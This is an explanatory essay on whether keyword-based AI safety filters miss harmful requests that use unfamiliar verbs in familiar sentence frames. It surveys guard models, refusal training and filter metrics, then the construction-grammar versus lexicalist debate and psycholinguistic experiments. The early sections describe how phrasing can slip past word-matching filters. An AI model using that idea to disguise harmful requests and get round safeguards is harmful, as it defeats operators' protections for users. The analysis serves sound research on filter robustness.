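# How far keyword-based safety filters miss harm expressed through sentence frames with novel verbs

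## Sentence frames, novel verbs and safety filters

Companies that run chatbots usually screen users' requests, and often the chatbot's answers, for harmful content. The simplest filters look for particular words. But English speakers can convey meaning by putting an unfamiliar verb into a familiar sentence pattern. Most people take "She mooped him something" to mean that something passed from her to him, even though "moop" is an invented verb. If a harmful request can work the same way, a filter that depends on known words may miss it.

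Linguists have studied sentence frames for decades, and AI safety researchers have tested keyword-based filters. But no published experiment appears to have tested safety filters on unfamiliar verbs in controlled sentence frames, so any answer about how much harm the filters miss is partly inference.

### Verbs, arguments and frames

A verb's arguments are the participants that go with it in a sentence. *Sneeze* normally takes one, the person who sneezes. *Kick* takes two. *Put* takes three, a person, a thing and the place where the person puts it, so "Pat put the ball" sounds unfinished. A sentence frame is the pattern of subject, verb, objects and prepositional phrases in a sentence, whatever words fill it.

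Two frames matter most here. The caused-motion frame has a subject, a verb, an object and a path phrase for where the object goes, as in "She put the ball in the box". The ditransitive frame has a subject, a verb and two objects with no preposition between them, as in "She gave him the apple". The linguist Adele Goldberg (2013), in *Argument Structure Constructions versus Lexical Rules or Derivational Verb Templates*, defines their meanings as "X causes Y to move (to/from) Z" and "X causes Y to receive Z", respectively.

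In both of these examples the verb alone could account for the meaning, since *put* already means causing something to move and *give* already means transfer. The evidence that the frame also contributes meaning comes from other sentences. Goldberg (1998), in *Patterns of Experience in Patterns of Language*, compares "Pat baked Chris a cake" with "Pat baked a cake for Chris". The verb and nouns are the same, but only the second sentence can describe Pat baking in Chris's place, as a favour, with the cake meant for somebody else. Similarly, Pat can send a package to the boarder or to the border, but "Pat sent the border a package" is odd, because the ditransitive frame requires a recipient and a border cannot receive anything. Goldberg calls a frame that the grammar stores with its own meaning an argument structure construction, though linguists dispute whether the meaning belongs to the frame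 or to the verbs.

Wherever it comes from, the meaning of a sentence frame is very general. The ditransitive frame usually describes a transfer, but in "Joe refused Bob a cookie", Bob gets no cookie. In "Pat blocked Chris out of the room", Chris does not enter. Some verbs don't fit a frame that works for their near-synonyms. People say "She told him the story" but rarely "She explained him the story". The frame also doesn't specify the action. In *The Relationships Between Verbs and Constructions* (1998), Goldberg accepts the psychologist Steven Pinker's point that meanings this abstract cannot distinguish *give* from *hand*, or *kick* from *throw*.

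Neither frame is harmful in itself, and the same slot can hold an apple or something dangerous. So when a sentence has an unknown verb, a safety filter has to look for harm in the combination of the frame, the nouns and the surrounding text.

### Four kinds of novel verb

A novel verb is one that the reader has not met, or has not met in this sentence frame. The term covers four different cases, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

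An invented verb such as *moop*, which linguists call a nonce verb, conveys almost nothing by itself. In "She mooped him something," the *-ed* marks only the past tense. Experimenters like nonce verbs because whatever people understand from such a sentence cannot come from memory of the verb. However, *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) used context sentences to establish some of its invented verbs as verbs of transfer and others as verbs of motion. When a language model handles such a verb correctly, it may be relying on the context sentences rather than the frame.

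The verb in "She sneezed the napkin off the table" is familiar, but *sneeze* does not ordinarily take an object or a path. Readers reinterpret it to fit the frame, a process called coercion, and usually take the verb to name the means, so here the sneezing moves the napkin. Such sentences also occur in fiction. The examples Goldberg collected include one from an Anne Tyler novel, in which a character tries to avoid "blinking the tears onto her cheeks".

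Nouns turn into verbs just as easily, as in "Arthur wristed the ball over the net", and here the noun is the clue to the verb's meaning. Goldberg distinguishes nouns that stand for what an agent does ("Ken Houdini'd his way out of the mailbag"), for what someone does with an instrument (*wristed*), and for an action that leads to a result ("The trainer kennelled the dogs"). According to *Verbing and Linguistic Innovation* (Michaelis and Hsiao, 2021), people work out which applies by combining the salient properties of the thing the noun names, the event structure of the clause, and their social and cultural knowledge, so the frame is one source among several.

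*How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) distinguishes coinages from existing words that take on a new sense. A reused word's older sense can offer clues to its meaning, as can any recognisable parts of a coinage. Some coinages offer few clues: one of the study's example sentences has a man "glizzle his day with laughter", and an outsider would understand *glizzle* there little better than *moop*. Unlike *moop*, though, slang in real circulation has a fairly settled meaning within some group, and a language model may well have seen it in training.

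The invented verb *moop* is the cleanest test of what a frame contributes, because *sneezed* and *wristed* test the frame and the word together. It is also the least typical test, since real messages presumably contain far more slang and repurposed nouns than purely invented words.

### Three safety layers

The target model is the language model that answers the user. Developers can guard it with separate filters, train it to decline harmful requests, or do both. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls the combination "defense in depth".

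A keyword filter checks text against a fixed list of words or patterns and reports whether anything matches. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, a manual page for Amazon's Bedrock service, describes a current example. The customer enters up to 10,000 items of at most three words each, and the filter looks for exact matches in prompts and responses. When it finds one, it either substitutes a prepared message or only reports the match. Microsoft offers block lists of the same maximum size, which also accept regular expressions, a notation for patterns that can cover several spellings at once. A matching prompt produces an error instead of an answer, and a matching answer is cut off at that point. Neither procedure works out who does what to whom.

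A guard model is a separate trained classifier, often itself a language model, that labels a request or an answer as safe or unsafe. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes two tasks for a guard, judging the user's prompt alone and judging the response in light of the prompt. Existing guards, such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard, estimate p(y | x), the probability of the label y (safe or unsafe) given the text x. *GLiGuard* (2026) also assigns a text to any of 14 categories of harm and detects whether the target model refused. According to OpenAI, a traditional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples without receiving the written policy behind the labels, so it has to infer that policy from what the unsafe examples have in common. The newer gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as a second input and returns a verdict with its reasoning, although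 classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. The operator decides what happens after an unsafe verdict. For example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a system that sends a biology request to a less capable model when a classifier flags it.

The target model can also decline a request itself. It takes in the conversation and produces an ordinary reply, with no separate verdict, so somebody has to judge from the reply whether the model refused. Developers produce this behaviour through refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down harmful requests. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the traditional aim as making the model either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. They warn that such training can be brittle when a prompt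 obscures that intent. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes the company's move, with GPT-5, to safe completion, which seeks the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. A reply may therefore be neither a refusal nor full compliance, which makes refusals harder to count.

### Recall and false-positive rate

Two numbers describe how well a filter works: recall, the share of harmful items it flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags. Suppose a filter checks 100 harmful messages and 900 harmless ones, and flags 80 of the harmful messages and 45 of the harmless ones. Its recall is 80/100, or 80%, and its false-positive rate is 45/900, or 5%. More than a third of the flagged messages (45 of 125) are harmless, even though the false-positive rate is only 5%.

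Neither number means much alone, since a filter that flagged every message would have perfect recall. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared guards on medical questions and found that Llama Guard and ShieldGemma both blocked over 98% of the harmful ones. Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of the harmless questions, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma, so ShieldGemma is the better filter for that purpose. Operators sometimes deliberately accept false positives. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 describes a wider "safety margin" in cybersecurity, within which the classifiers block some benign requests as a precaution.

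The corresponding measures for the target model's own refusals are the rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and the rate of over-refusal on benign ones. Anthropic discusses both in its system card for Claude Opus 5. When researchers test a filter and a target model together, the results don't measure either one separately. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, put a filter in front of a system built on a small language model. The system answered 527 of 720 harmful prompts (73.2%) without the filter and 17 (2.4%) with it. With the filter, the number of harmless prompts left unanswered rose from 3 to 27 out of 250. A tiered version, which also reviewed some of the answers, let through 40 harmful prompts and turned away 10 harmless ones. The drop from 527 to 17 does not give the filter's recall, because the system already left 193 harmful prompts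 unanswered without it.

Overall recall can also hide failures on novel verbs. If 5 of the 100 harmful messages in the example used a novel verb, a filter could miss all five, flag the other 95 and still have a recall of 95%. A proper test would compare recall on requests with novel verbs to recall on the same requests with ordinary verbs in the same frames. It would also need harmless sentences with the novel verbs, because otherwise a filter that flagged every unknown word would score highest, even though it would block anyone who wrote that Arthur wristed the ball over the net.

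### Four questions in one

How far keyword-based filters miss harm in such sentences depends on the answers to four narrower questions:

1. Does the sentence frame carry meaning apart from its verb?
2. Do readers and language models recover that meaning when they do not know the verb?
3. Do the safety layers respond to it?
4. Do the data used to train those layers teach them to?

A filter's miss matters only if the target model understands the sentence, because a model that cannot interpret the verb is unlikely to give a harmful answer. The risk arises when the model recovers the meaning but the safety layers around it do not. Researchers can test the model's understanding fairly directly. *CxMP* (2026), a benchmark of sentence patterns, tests whether a model can tell who gave and who received in a ditransitive sentence, and who caused the motion and who moved in a caused-motion sentence.

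An exact-match list cannot respond to the frame itself, so the open part of the third question concerns guard models and refusal training. Both depend heavily on examples. If nearly all the harmful examples in a training set contain openly harmful words, a classifier can label them correctly from those words alone. Researchers call this kind of surface feature a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but does not define it. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can score well on test messages with the same vocabulary and still fail when an unfamiliar verb replaces the expected word.

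## Two accounts of where the meaning of a frame comes from

Linguists agree that the sneeze moves the napkin in "She sneezed the napkin off the table", but they disagree about what adds the meaning of motion. Construction grammarians attribute it to the frame, while lexicalists attribute it to the verb. Lexicalists hold that a rule of English derives a second verb from plain *sneeze*. This second verb takes an object and a path phrase, and it gives the sentence its structure.

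### A grammar of meaningful frames

Goldberg set out the constructional theory in a 1995 book and has revised it several times since. Goldberg's 2013 list of English argument structure constructions, which she describes as incomplete, has five entries:

| Frame | Parts | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditransitive | subject, verb, two objects | She gave him something | X causes Y to receive Z |
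| Caused motion | subject, verb, object, path phrase | She put the ball in the box | X causes Y to move to or from Z |
| Resultative | subject, verb, object, adjective phrase | He made her crazy | X causes Y to become Z |
| Intransitive motion | subject, verb, path phrase | She went down the street | X moves to or from Y |
| *Way* construction | subject, verb, "her way", path phrase | She made her way into the room | X creates a path and moves along it |

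The glosses are approximate. Elsewhere in the same article, Goldberg paraphrases the ditransitive as "x intends to cause y to receive z", which allows for cases where Sam bakes Pat a cake but Pat never gets it.

A verb has its own participant roles, as Goldberg calls them, which can be very specific. *Load*, for example, has a loader, the stuff loaded and a container. The frame has more general argument roles, which for caused motion are a cause, a theme (the thing that moves) and a path. A sentence makes sense when the two sets of roles fuse, so that each participant of the verb also fills a role in the frame.

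Keeping the two sets apart lets Goldberg explain why near-paraphrases with the same verb differ in meaning. The verb gives "Pat loaded hay onto the truck" and "Pat loaded the truck with hay" the same three participants, but the frames assign them different roles. In the first sentence, the hay is the theme and the truck is where it ends up, and a single bale would be enough. In the second, the truck is the patient, the thing the action affects, so people understand that Pat filled it or at least changed its condition.

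Two principles limit which roles can fuse. Under the Semantic Coherence Principle, a participant can fill a role only if people can see it as an instance of that role. A kicker is a kind of agent, for example, so *kick* can enter a frame whose subject is an agent. The Correspondence Principle concerns a verb's "profiled" participants, which speakers must mention unless the listener can tell what they are. It is strange, for example, to say "She loaded the trucks" and then ask what she loaded onto them. Profiled participants must normally go in the frame's prominent positions, which are the subject, the object and the second object of a ditransitive. If a verb has three profiled participants, as *load* does, one of them may go in a prepositional phrase.

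Individual frames add further conditions. Boas's *Cognitive Construction Grammar* gives an example from Goldberg's 1995 book: the cause in a caused-motion sentence can be an agent or a natural force but not an instrument.

### The napkin, role by role

*Sneeze* has one participant, the sneezer, and it is profiled. The caused-motion frame has three roles, so they line up like this:

| Phrase | Role in the frame | Participant of *sneeze* |
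|---|---|---|
| She | cause | sneezer |
| the napkin | theme | none |
| off the table | path | none |

In *She sneezed the napkin off the table*, the sneezer fuses with the cause. Semantic coherence allows this because people know that a sneeze expels air and that moving air can shift a napkin. The Correspondence Principle also allows it because the cause is the subject, which is a prominent position. The frame supplies the roles for the napkin and the path, since *sneeze* has neither. The verb specifies the means, so the sentence means that she caused the napkin to move off the table by sneezing.

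How much the frame adds depends on the verb. Boas compares *sneeze* with *push*, which already has a pusher and a thing pushed, so the frame adds only the path. *Put* already has all three participants, so the frame's meaning is redundant. With an invented verb, the frame would have to add even more than it does with *sneeze*, supplying all three roles, because the reader knows none of the verb's participants.

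The theory also narrows down what the unknown verb could mean. In her 1998 paper, Goldberg found that a verb's meaning is often a more specific version of its frame's meaning, as *put* is of causing something to move. Otherwise, what the verb describes is usually a cause or a result of what the frame describes. "The bottle floated into the cave" is fine if the floating carried the bottle in, but wrong if somebody carried it in while it floated in a bowl of water. "The car screeched out of the driveway" works because the motion produces the screech. Even "The Joneses summered in New Hampshire" fits, because summer is a time for travel, whereas *month* isn't used this way. Goldberg found exceptions, among them *refuse* and *deny*, but a reader who guesses that an unknown verb in the caused-motion frame names what made the object move will probably be right.

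### When verb and frame conflict

In 2004, the linguist Laura Michaelis stated the general rule behind coercion as the Override Principle. When a word's meaning does not fit the grammatical structure around it, the meaning conforms to the structure. This applies to nouns as well as verbs. In "Give me some blanket", *some* before a singular noun calls for a substance, so listeners take *blanket* to mean an amount of covering.

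The principle matters little for nonce verbs such as *moop*, which have no established meaning for the frame to override. It matters more for familiar verbs in unfamiliar frames, though verbs like *refuse* show that it needs some qualification. The frame seems to override the meaning of a verb that has nothing to do with transfer, but not the meaning of a verb that says no transfer took place.

### The argument from implausible verbs

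Goldberg's main argument for this account is that the alternative requires verbs that no language would have. If the verb always determined the frame, English would need a special verb *sneeze* that meant "cause to move by sneezing". It would need many more such verbs, because most verbs appear in several frames. People can cough, cough milk out of their noses, cough themselves hoarse and cough their way to the emergency room, and Goldberg counts at least seven frames for *cough*.

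Her test is whether some language might plausibly have a separate word for one of these meanings. She imagines a verb *kamo*, "to cause to move by coughing", and finds it unlikely because the event is too rare to need its own word. A stronger example from her collection is a remark that Demi Moore thought a certain move would "Halle Berry her back to the B List". It seems unlikely that English already had a verb *Halle Berry* with this meaning.

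She also argues that starting from verbs hides what sentences have in common. Aliza can give a book to Zach, throw it to the ground or over the hedge, or load hay onto a wagon. The sentences for these actions have the same parts in the same arrangement, and all describe caused motion, if giving counts as metaphorical motion. One frame covers them, and the prepositions and verbs supply the rest of the meaning. A linguist who begins with pairs of related sentences ("gave Zach a book", "gave a book to Zach") is likely to write separate rules for verbs like *give*, *throw* and *load* instead.

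### Lexical accounts: the frame comes from the verb

Lexicalists start by observing that a verb keeps its participants when the sentence around it changes. "Rabbits nibble carrots", "carrots get nibbled by rabbits" and "a partly nibbled carrot" all involve something that nibbles and something that is nibbled. Müller and Wechsler (2014), in *Lexical Approaches to Argument Structure*, conclude that speakers store with *nibble* a list of its arguments, which is more abstract than any particular sentence pattern. The entry lists two noun phrases, x and y, which together with the verb mean nibble(x, y). Lexical rules relate this entry to the passive *nibbled*, the adjective *nibbled* and so on, and a few general rules of syntax position the noun phrases in the sentence.

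Some lexicalists go further and derive the list of arguments from the verb's meaning. The best-known case is the dative alternation, the choice between "Walt gave Jesse the book" and "Walt gave the book to Jesse". *Meaning, metaphor, and argument structure* (Nisbet, 2020) summarises two versions of this account. Steven Pinker proposed in 1989 that the two frames express different events: "gave Jesse the book" expresses X causing Y to have Z, and "gave the book to Jesse" expresses X causing Z to go to Y. A rule turns one event structure into the other, and general mapping rules then produce the matching frame. Because the rule does not apply to every verb, Pinker restricted it to narrow classes, such as verbs of giving and verbs of future having.

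Malka Rappaport Hovav and Beth Levin argued in 2008 that this is true only of some verbs. People can say "throw the ball halfway to Maria", "throw the ball over the fence" and "Where did you throw the ball?", but "give the ball over the fence" and "Where did you give the ball?" sound odd. So *throw* and *send* can express caused motion, while *give* expresses caused possession in both frames, even with *to*. If they are right, the frame with *to* does not by itself determine the type of event, and a reader could not tell from "She mooped it to Maria" whether Maria got it.

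### The same sentence as a derived verb

Müller and Wechsler's analysis of the napkin sentence uses a lexical rule. In their reply to critics, Müller and Wechsler (2014), in *Two Sides of the Same Slim Boojum*, write out a rule for caused motion, which they take from later work by Michaelis. With the technical apparatus removed, it takes one verb as input and licenses another:

- Input: *sneeze*, with one argument (NP₁). Meaning: NP₁ sneezes.
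- Output: *sneeze*, with three arguments (NP₁, NP₂ and a path phrase). Meaning: NP₁ sneezes, and NP₁ causes NP₂ to move along the path.

*She* is NP₁ in both. The rule adds NP₂, which is *the napkin*, and the path phrase, which is *off the table*. Ordinary English syntax then combines the three-argument verb with its arguments as it would combine *put* with an agent, a thing and a place. Other rules can also apply to the output, so "The napkin was sneezed off the table" needs no special rule.

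The rule adds the same two roles as Goldberg's frame and gives them the same meaning. It comes from Michaelis, although her Override Principle belongs to the constructional account. She calls the rule a "derivational construction", but Müller and Wechsler argue that it is a lexical rule.

Müller and Wechsler also use this to answer the argument from implausible verbs. They distinguish entries, which speakers store, from items that a rule derives as needed, so nobody has to store a verb that means "cause to move by sneezing". The rule also keeps the verb's meaning as a separate part of the derived meaning. For "Mary kicked Joe the ball", it yields cause(kick(x, y), receive(z, y)) rather than the single three-way relation cause-to-receive-by-kicking(x, y, z). Goldberg's theory produces the same structure by combining the meanings of the verb and the frame.

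The reply seems to succeed, at least for rules of this kind. Goldberg's argument works against a dictionary full of stored senses, a view some lexicalists may have held. But her 2013 article distinguishes older lexical rules from what she calls derivational verb templates, which attach to a verb like an invisible suffix and leave the original verb recognisable inside the new one. She accepts that templates need not imply implausible senses, and calls them "close cousins" of her own constructions.

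### Where the two accounts still come apart

The remaining dispute is largely over whether the extra arguments attach to the word or to the clause. Müller and Wechsler's most direct evidence is a sentence from the web: "She then offered and made me a wonderful espresso". Verbs joined by *and* generally have to take the same arguments. *Offer* can take a recipient on its own, but *make* ordinarily takes only a maker and a thing made. If a frame supplied the recipient, *made* would still lack one when it joined *offered*. A lexical rule avoids the problem by giving *made* a recipient before the two verbs combine.

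Goldberg replies that joined verbs need only occur in the same argument structure construction, so the ditransitive frame can apply to "offered and made" as a pair. Müller and Wechsler answer that nobody has worked out this proposal in enough detail to check for side effects. They add that it fails for sentences like "The club requested and was granted a permit", where one verb is active and the other passive. This looks like an advantage for the lexical account, though it concerns how sentences are put together, not what people understand by them.

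Word formation gives more ambiguous evidence. Goldberg points out that people reposition books and refill tubs, but do not "resneeze" the foam off a cappuccino. She argues that *re-* attaches to verbs that are already causative, so *sneeze* cannot have become one. She later made a similar argument from *-able*, since the foam is not "sneezable off the cappuccino". Müller and Wechsler respond that books are not "puttable into boxes" either, although *put* has always taken an object and a path. In their view, English *-able* does not readily attach to verbs that require a goal or result phrase, whatever the verb's origin. It does attach to *outrun*, which gets its object only from the prefix *out-*, so a slow zombie is "out-runnable". German lacks the restriction and allows an adjective meaning "off-sneezable". This answers the argument from *-able*, but they spend much less time on their claim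 that a similar condition applies to *re-*.

Idioms favour Goldberg more clearly. In "She laughed her way across town", the object must be *way*, and the word before it must refer back to the subject, so "She laughed a way across town" is unacceptable. A verb-based analysis needs a verb *laugh* that requires these details, and Goldberg knows of no language whose verbs, or visible verb affixes, have such requirements. Müller and Wechsler accept that some multi-word patterns, such as "student after student", have their own meanings. They deny only that such patterns can replace lexical rules.

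They also deny that coercion supports frames in particular. A waiter can ask "Who is the ham sandwich?" and mean the customer who ordered it. Someone who is asked "What are you eating?" can answer "Rabbit" and mean the meat, with no sentence frame at all. If people reinterpret words this freely, their reinterpretation of *sneeze* may be part of the same general habit.

Some of the meaning that seems to come from a frame may come from a preposition instead. Müller and Wechsler note that *to* goes with many verbs of communication (*talk to*, *explain to*, *sing to*), and that people take the cough in "John coughed to the auctioneer" as a signal. The sense of signalling, which goes beyond the meaning of *cough*, may come from *to*, a very common word.

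### Why nobody says "explain me this"

The best evidence for the lexical account is that near-synonyms such as *tell* and *explain* take different frames. English allows "banish a rabbit" but not "vanish a rabbit". Müller and Wechsler add that *dine* cannot take the food as a direct object, *eat* can take it or omit it, and *devour* requires it. *Depend* needs *on* before its object, while *trust* takes a direct object. English speakers wait *for* someone, while German speakers wait *auf* ("on") someone. German also has two verbs for "meet" whose objects take different cases. These differences should not occur if frames carried their own meanings and admitted any verb that suited them. The information about which frame a verb takes therefore has to be stored with the verb, and lexicalists think this leaves little need for a separate frame.

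Goldberg agrees that speakers know such facts verb by verb. In her theory, general frames sit above more specific patterns that record which verbs people have heard in which frames. Speakers extend a frame to a new verb more readily if they have heard the frame with many different verbs, and if the new verb resembles them. She attributes the block on *explain* mainly to statistical preemption.

Preemption works by competition between two ways of saying the same thing. With *tell*, adults often use the ditransitive frame, as in "She told him the story". With *explain*, they keep saying "She explained the story to him", even where the ditransitive would have suited the occasion. After hearing this enough times, a child concludes that *explain* does not go in the ditransitive frame. The child needs to hear another wording where the ditransitive was expected; the rarity of "explained him the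 story" isn't enough, because most sentences are rare. *Sneeze* hardly ever occurs with a napkin, but no other wording regularly competes with "She sneezed the napkin off the table", so people can use it the first time they need it.

Perek and Goldberg (2017), in *Linguistic generalization on the basis of function*, tested this on adults learning a miniature language with two word orders, one for actions with strong effects and one for those with weak effects. Participants readily used verbs in whichever order suited the meaning, even verbs they had heard in only one order. When one of the six verbs kept the same order for both kinds of effect, participants became much more cautious about using that verb and the others they had learned in a new order. They still chose the order by meaning for new verbs.

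The lexicalists object less to preemption than to the claim that it favours frames. A lexical rule can carry conditions and probabilities too. Müller and Wechsler describe a lexicon with classes of verbs arranged from specific to general, where specific facts can block general ones. On their account, a child starts with single verbs and gradually applies a rule to wider classes. They also dispute that construction grammar is simpler. They argue that if speakers must learn which verbs go in which frames, each pairing corresponds to one of the derived verbs that Goldberg finds implausible. Goldberg, on the other side of the debate, makes much the same point in her 2013 article, where she describes partial productivity as an equivalent problem for every theory.

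Some constructionists have moved towards the lexicalists here. Boas and others think that Goldberg's general frames are too powerful and allow sentences that nobody says. They propose a "mini-construction" for each sense of a verb, with its own syntax, and keep the abstract frames only for broad generalisations. So the gap between *tell* and *explain* shows that speakers know a great deal about individual verbs, but not that they know nothing about frames. Hardly anyone in the debate now seems to rely on that stronger claim.

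### Event meaning does not determine the frame

Nisbet's objection applies to a different part of the lexical account, the idea that a verb's meaning determines its syntax. Near-synonyms are a problem for this idea because they can take different frames. We can say "Walt showed Skyler the hiding place" but not "Walt revealed Skyler the hiding place", and "he told her the problem" but "he informed her of the problem". Verbs that share a frame can also describe different kinds of events. "Give", "promise", "offer", "owe" and "show" all take the ditransitive, but while giving someone money means that they receive it, promising, offering or owing it does not, and showing it only lets them see it.

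Nisbet considers figurative language the more serious difficulty. "The helmet gave Athelstan an idea" and "Jesse gave the formula a go" are ordinary English, but both should be ungrammatical if *give* requires an agent, a recipient and a thing received. A helmet is not an agent, for example, and an idea cannot be handed over. Rappaport Hovav and Levin allow for such cases by taking "possession" broadly. Nisbet replies that a notion this broad predicts nothing, since "Skyler gave the door a coat of paint" and "Skyler put a coat of paint on the door" describe the same event, and one could just as well call both motion.

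He concludes that a verb's entry must list its syntactic and semantic arguments separately, and that only the syntactic list determines which sentences are grammatical. The semantic list still guides interpretation. Because people expect the subject of *give* to be a giver, they understand the helmet as the source of the idea. His account is still lexical, and most of his criticism does not apply to Müller and Wechsler, who also store syntactic arguments with the verb. His argument does weaken any theory in which event meaning alone produces the frame.

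Readers who meet an unknown verb reason in the other direction, from the frame to the event. Nisbet's examples matter for them too. "The news gave her a shock" has the same frame as "The clerk gave her a receipt", but only the clerk hands anything over. The nouns often determine whether the transfer is literal.

### What the dispute changes for filters

On both accounts, a reader can work out roughly what type of event an unknown verb describes. For Goldberg, the reader recognises the ditransitive frame in "She mooped him something" and takes the idea of transfer directly from it. Müller and Wechsler describe a lexical route, using "Jimmy mooped daddy the ball". The ending shows that *mooped* is a verb. The noun phrases refer to people and a thing, not to times or places, so they must be the verb's arguments. Only a ditransitive verb can combine with all of them, and ditransitive verbs describe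 transfer, so mooping must be some kind of transfer from Jimmy to daddy.

A filter that recognises events only by verbs it already knows would therefore lose information whichever account is right. It would find some nouns but no event in "Jimmy mooped daddy the ball". It would recognise a sneeze in "She sneezed the napkin off the table" but miss that the sneeze moved the napkin.

The accounts do differ over plain transitive sentences, such as "She mooped it", which may matter more in practice because so many requests have this form. In her 1998 paper, Goldberg gave the transitive frame a meaning too, roughly that X acts on Y. Müller and Wechsler doubt that it has one, because people love, want, own and see things without acting on them, and a cereal can contain sugar. If the lexicalists are right, even a filter that identified frames perfectly could infer a fair amount about an unknown verb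 with two objects or a path phrase, but almost nothing about one with a single object.

A filter can't rely on the gaps that preemption explains either, because people can understand a sentence that breaks a convention of English. Perek and Goldberg note that people judge sentences like "Don't giggle me" to be less than fully acceptable but still understand them easily. Likewise, a reader knows what someone who writes "explain me this" wants.

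## What people understand when the verb is unknown

Psychologists have found, using invented verbs and nouns turned into verbs, that people can usually tell roughly what kind of event an unknown verb describes, as both accounts predict. The experiments are less helpful in choosing between the accounts, because someone who takes "She mooped him something" to describe a transfer may be relying on the frame or guessing that *moop* is a verb like *give*.

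### Asking people directly

In the best-known result, 60% of people asked what *moop* means in that sentence answered "give", and the rest offered other meanings that involve a literal or metaphorical transfer, such as "tell". Goldberg reports these figures in her 2013 article and credits them to a 1995 study by Ahrens and her own 1995 book.

The rest of the sentence must have suggested the transfer, but *give* is also by far the most common verb in this frame. *Evidence for automatic accessing of constructional meaning* (Johnson and Goldberg, 2013) cites earlier counts in which *give* makes up close to half of all ditransitive sentences. People who just recalled the verb they had heard most often in such sentences would also have said "give", so the result fits both explanations.

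In 2006, Kako replaced the meaningful nouns with nonsense words too. Lebani and Lenci (2016) describe how he collected judgements about six frames using sentences such as "The grack mecked the zarg". Goldberg cites this study as evidence that people use the meaning of the frame even when every content word is nonsense. The study does show that people can manage without words like *him* and *something*, which suggest a person and a thing. However, a nonsense sentence with the right shape could still remind people of real verbs, so this experiment doesn't separate the accounts either.

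### Nouns used as verbs

Kaschak and Glenberg (2000), in *Constructing Meaning*, turned nouns into verbs instead. Students read pairs of sentences such as "Lyn crutched Tom her apple so he wouldn't starve" and "Lyn crutched her apple so Tom wouldn't starve". Both sentences mention the same people and things, but only the first is ditransitive. One group of 17 students chose which sentence more strongly implied a given statement. For "Tom got the apple", they chose the ditransitive sentence 80% of the time, compared with 92% when the verbs were ordinary ones such as *bought*. For "Lyn acted on the apple", they chose it 4% of the time.

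Another 17 students read one sentence at a time and chose between two definitions of the verb. They picked "to transfer using a crutch" over "to act on using a crutch" 61% of the time after a ditransitive sentence and 42% of the time after a transitive one. Kaschak and Glenberg point out that neither definition is really wrong, since transferring an apple is one way of acting on it.

The 80% and 61% figures are not directly comparable, because the two groups did different tasks. The gap between them still seems to favour the constructional account, in which the frame supplies the transfer. A sentence can then mean that Tom got the apple even though *crutch* only means hitting or pushing something with a crutch. But Müller and Wechsler's lexical rules would allow the same gap, because they also keep the original verb's meaning as a separate part of the derived meaning.

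In *Actions and Events*, a doctoral dissertation from Heidelberg, Nicolaisen (2023) raises a different problem, which is that the answer options may have suggested the idea of transfer to participants. Kaschak and Glenberg's second experiment largely avoids this by having 64 new students read short stories and then write their own paraphrase of the last sentence or definition of its verb. In one story, Lyn boasts that she can hit anything with anything and grabs a crutch to prove it. In another, she and Tom are in neighbouring prison cells with a narrow crack in the wall between them.

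| What students wrote | Transfer after ditransitive sentence | Transfer after transitive sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the sentence | 65% | 52% |
| Definition of the verb | 50% | 35% |

So the frame still made a modest difference. Even after a transitive sentence, about half of the paraphrases said that Tom got the apple, which the students must have inferred from the story. About a third of the paraphrases of ditransitive sentences did not say so, although the scoring was strict. For example, "Lyn pushed the apple through the crack" did not count as a transfer.

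The stories also changed how people understood "crutching". In the first, the crutch works as a bat, and in the second as a pole. After the baseball story, readers were quicker to confirm that the crutch was sturdy than that it could help with injuries, although people associate crutches more with injuries than with sturdiness. In another experiment, readers found the sentence "Rachel chaired the scientist his mail" harder if they had read that the chair's wheels were missing. Kaschak and Glenberg conclude that the frame specifies a general scene, and that people fill in the details from what they know about the objects.

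In 2009, Goldwater and Markman used nouns turned into verbs to test whether readers infer a participant that the sentence doesn't mention. As Johnson and Goldberg describe the study, people were more likely to reject "The ripe tomatoes had sauced well to complement the pasta" as nonsense than the same sentence with "were sauced well". "To complement the pasta" expresses someone's purpose, so the sentence needs a cook, and only the passive version implies one. Readers therefore inferred an unmentioned agent for a verb they had probably never seen. This result also fits both accounts, because lexicalists derive passive verbs with a rule that keeps the agent in the verb's meaning.

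### Understanding without time to reflect

Most of these tasks ask people directly what a sentence means or whether it makes sense, and give them time to reason about it. Johnson and Goldberg tested whether people understand a frame's meaning without trying to. They gave 40 Princeton undergraduates one second to read aloud a sentence such as "He daxed her the norp". A string of letters appeared 0.3 seconds later, and the students pressed a key to show whether it was a real word. Half the students saw *gave* after a ditransitive sentence, and the other half saw it after a mismatched one, such as "She vakoed it from her". The table shows how many milliseconds faster students recognized each verb after a matching frame.

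| Frame | Most frequent verb | Less frequent verb | Related verb that hardly ever occurs in the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditransitive | gave: 137 | handed: 135 | transferred: 106 |
| Caused motion | put: 104 | placed: 82 | decorated: 6 |
| Removal ("took it from her") | took: 120 | removed: 128 | ousted: 132 |
| Resultative | made: 86 | turned: −35 | transformed: −7 |

The students probably had no time to work out a strategy, and one would rarely have helped, since only one trial in ten paired a sentence with a related verb. The resultative frame had no reliable effect. Johnson and Goldberg suspect that their comparison sentences caused this, because *made* and *turned* also fit the caused-motion frame, as in "She turned the clay into a vase".

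The result for *transferred* is the most interesting for the dispute. Johnson and Goldberg searched a corpus of 400 million words and never found *transferred* in the pattern they were testing. People are therefore very unlikely to have remembered the verb from that frame, yet they recognised it faster. Still, the nonsense sentence could have brought *gave* to mind, and *gave* could have brought up *transferred*. Johnson and Goldberg argue against this because the effect did not shrink significantly from the first column of verbs to the last. That is weak evidence with only four verbs in each column, and the average effect did fall, from 111 to 77 to 59 milliseconds. The effect in the last column was also not significant when they tested whether it held across verbs.

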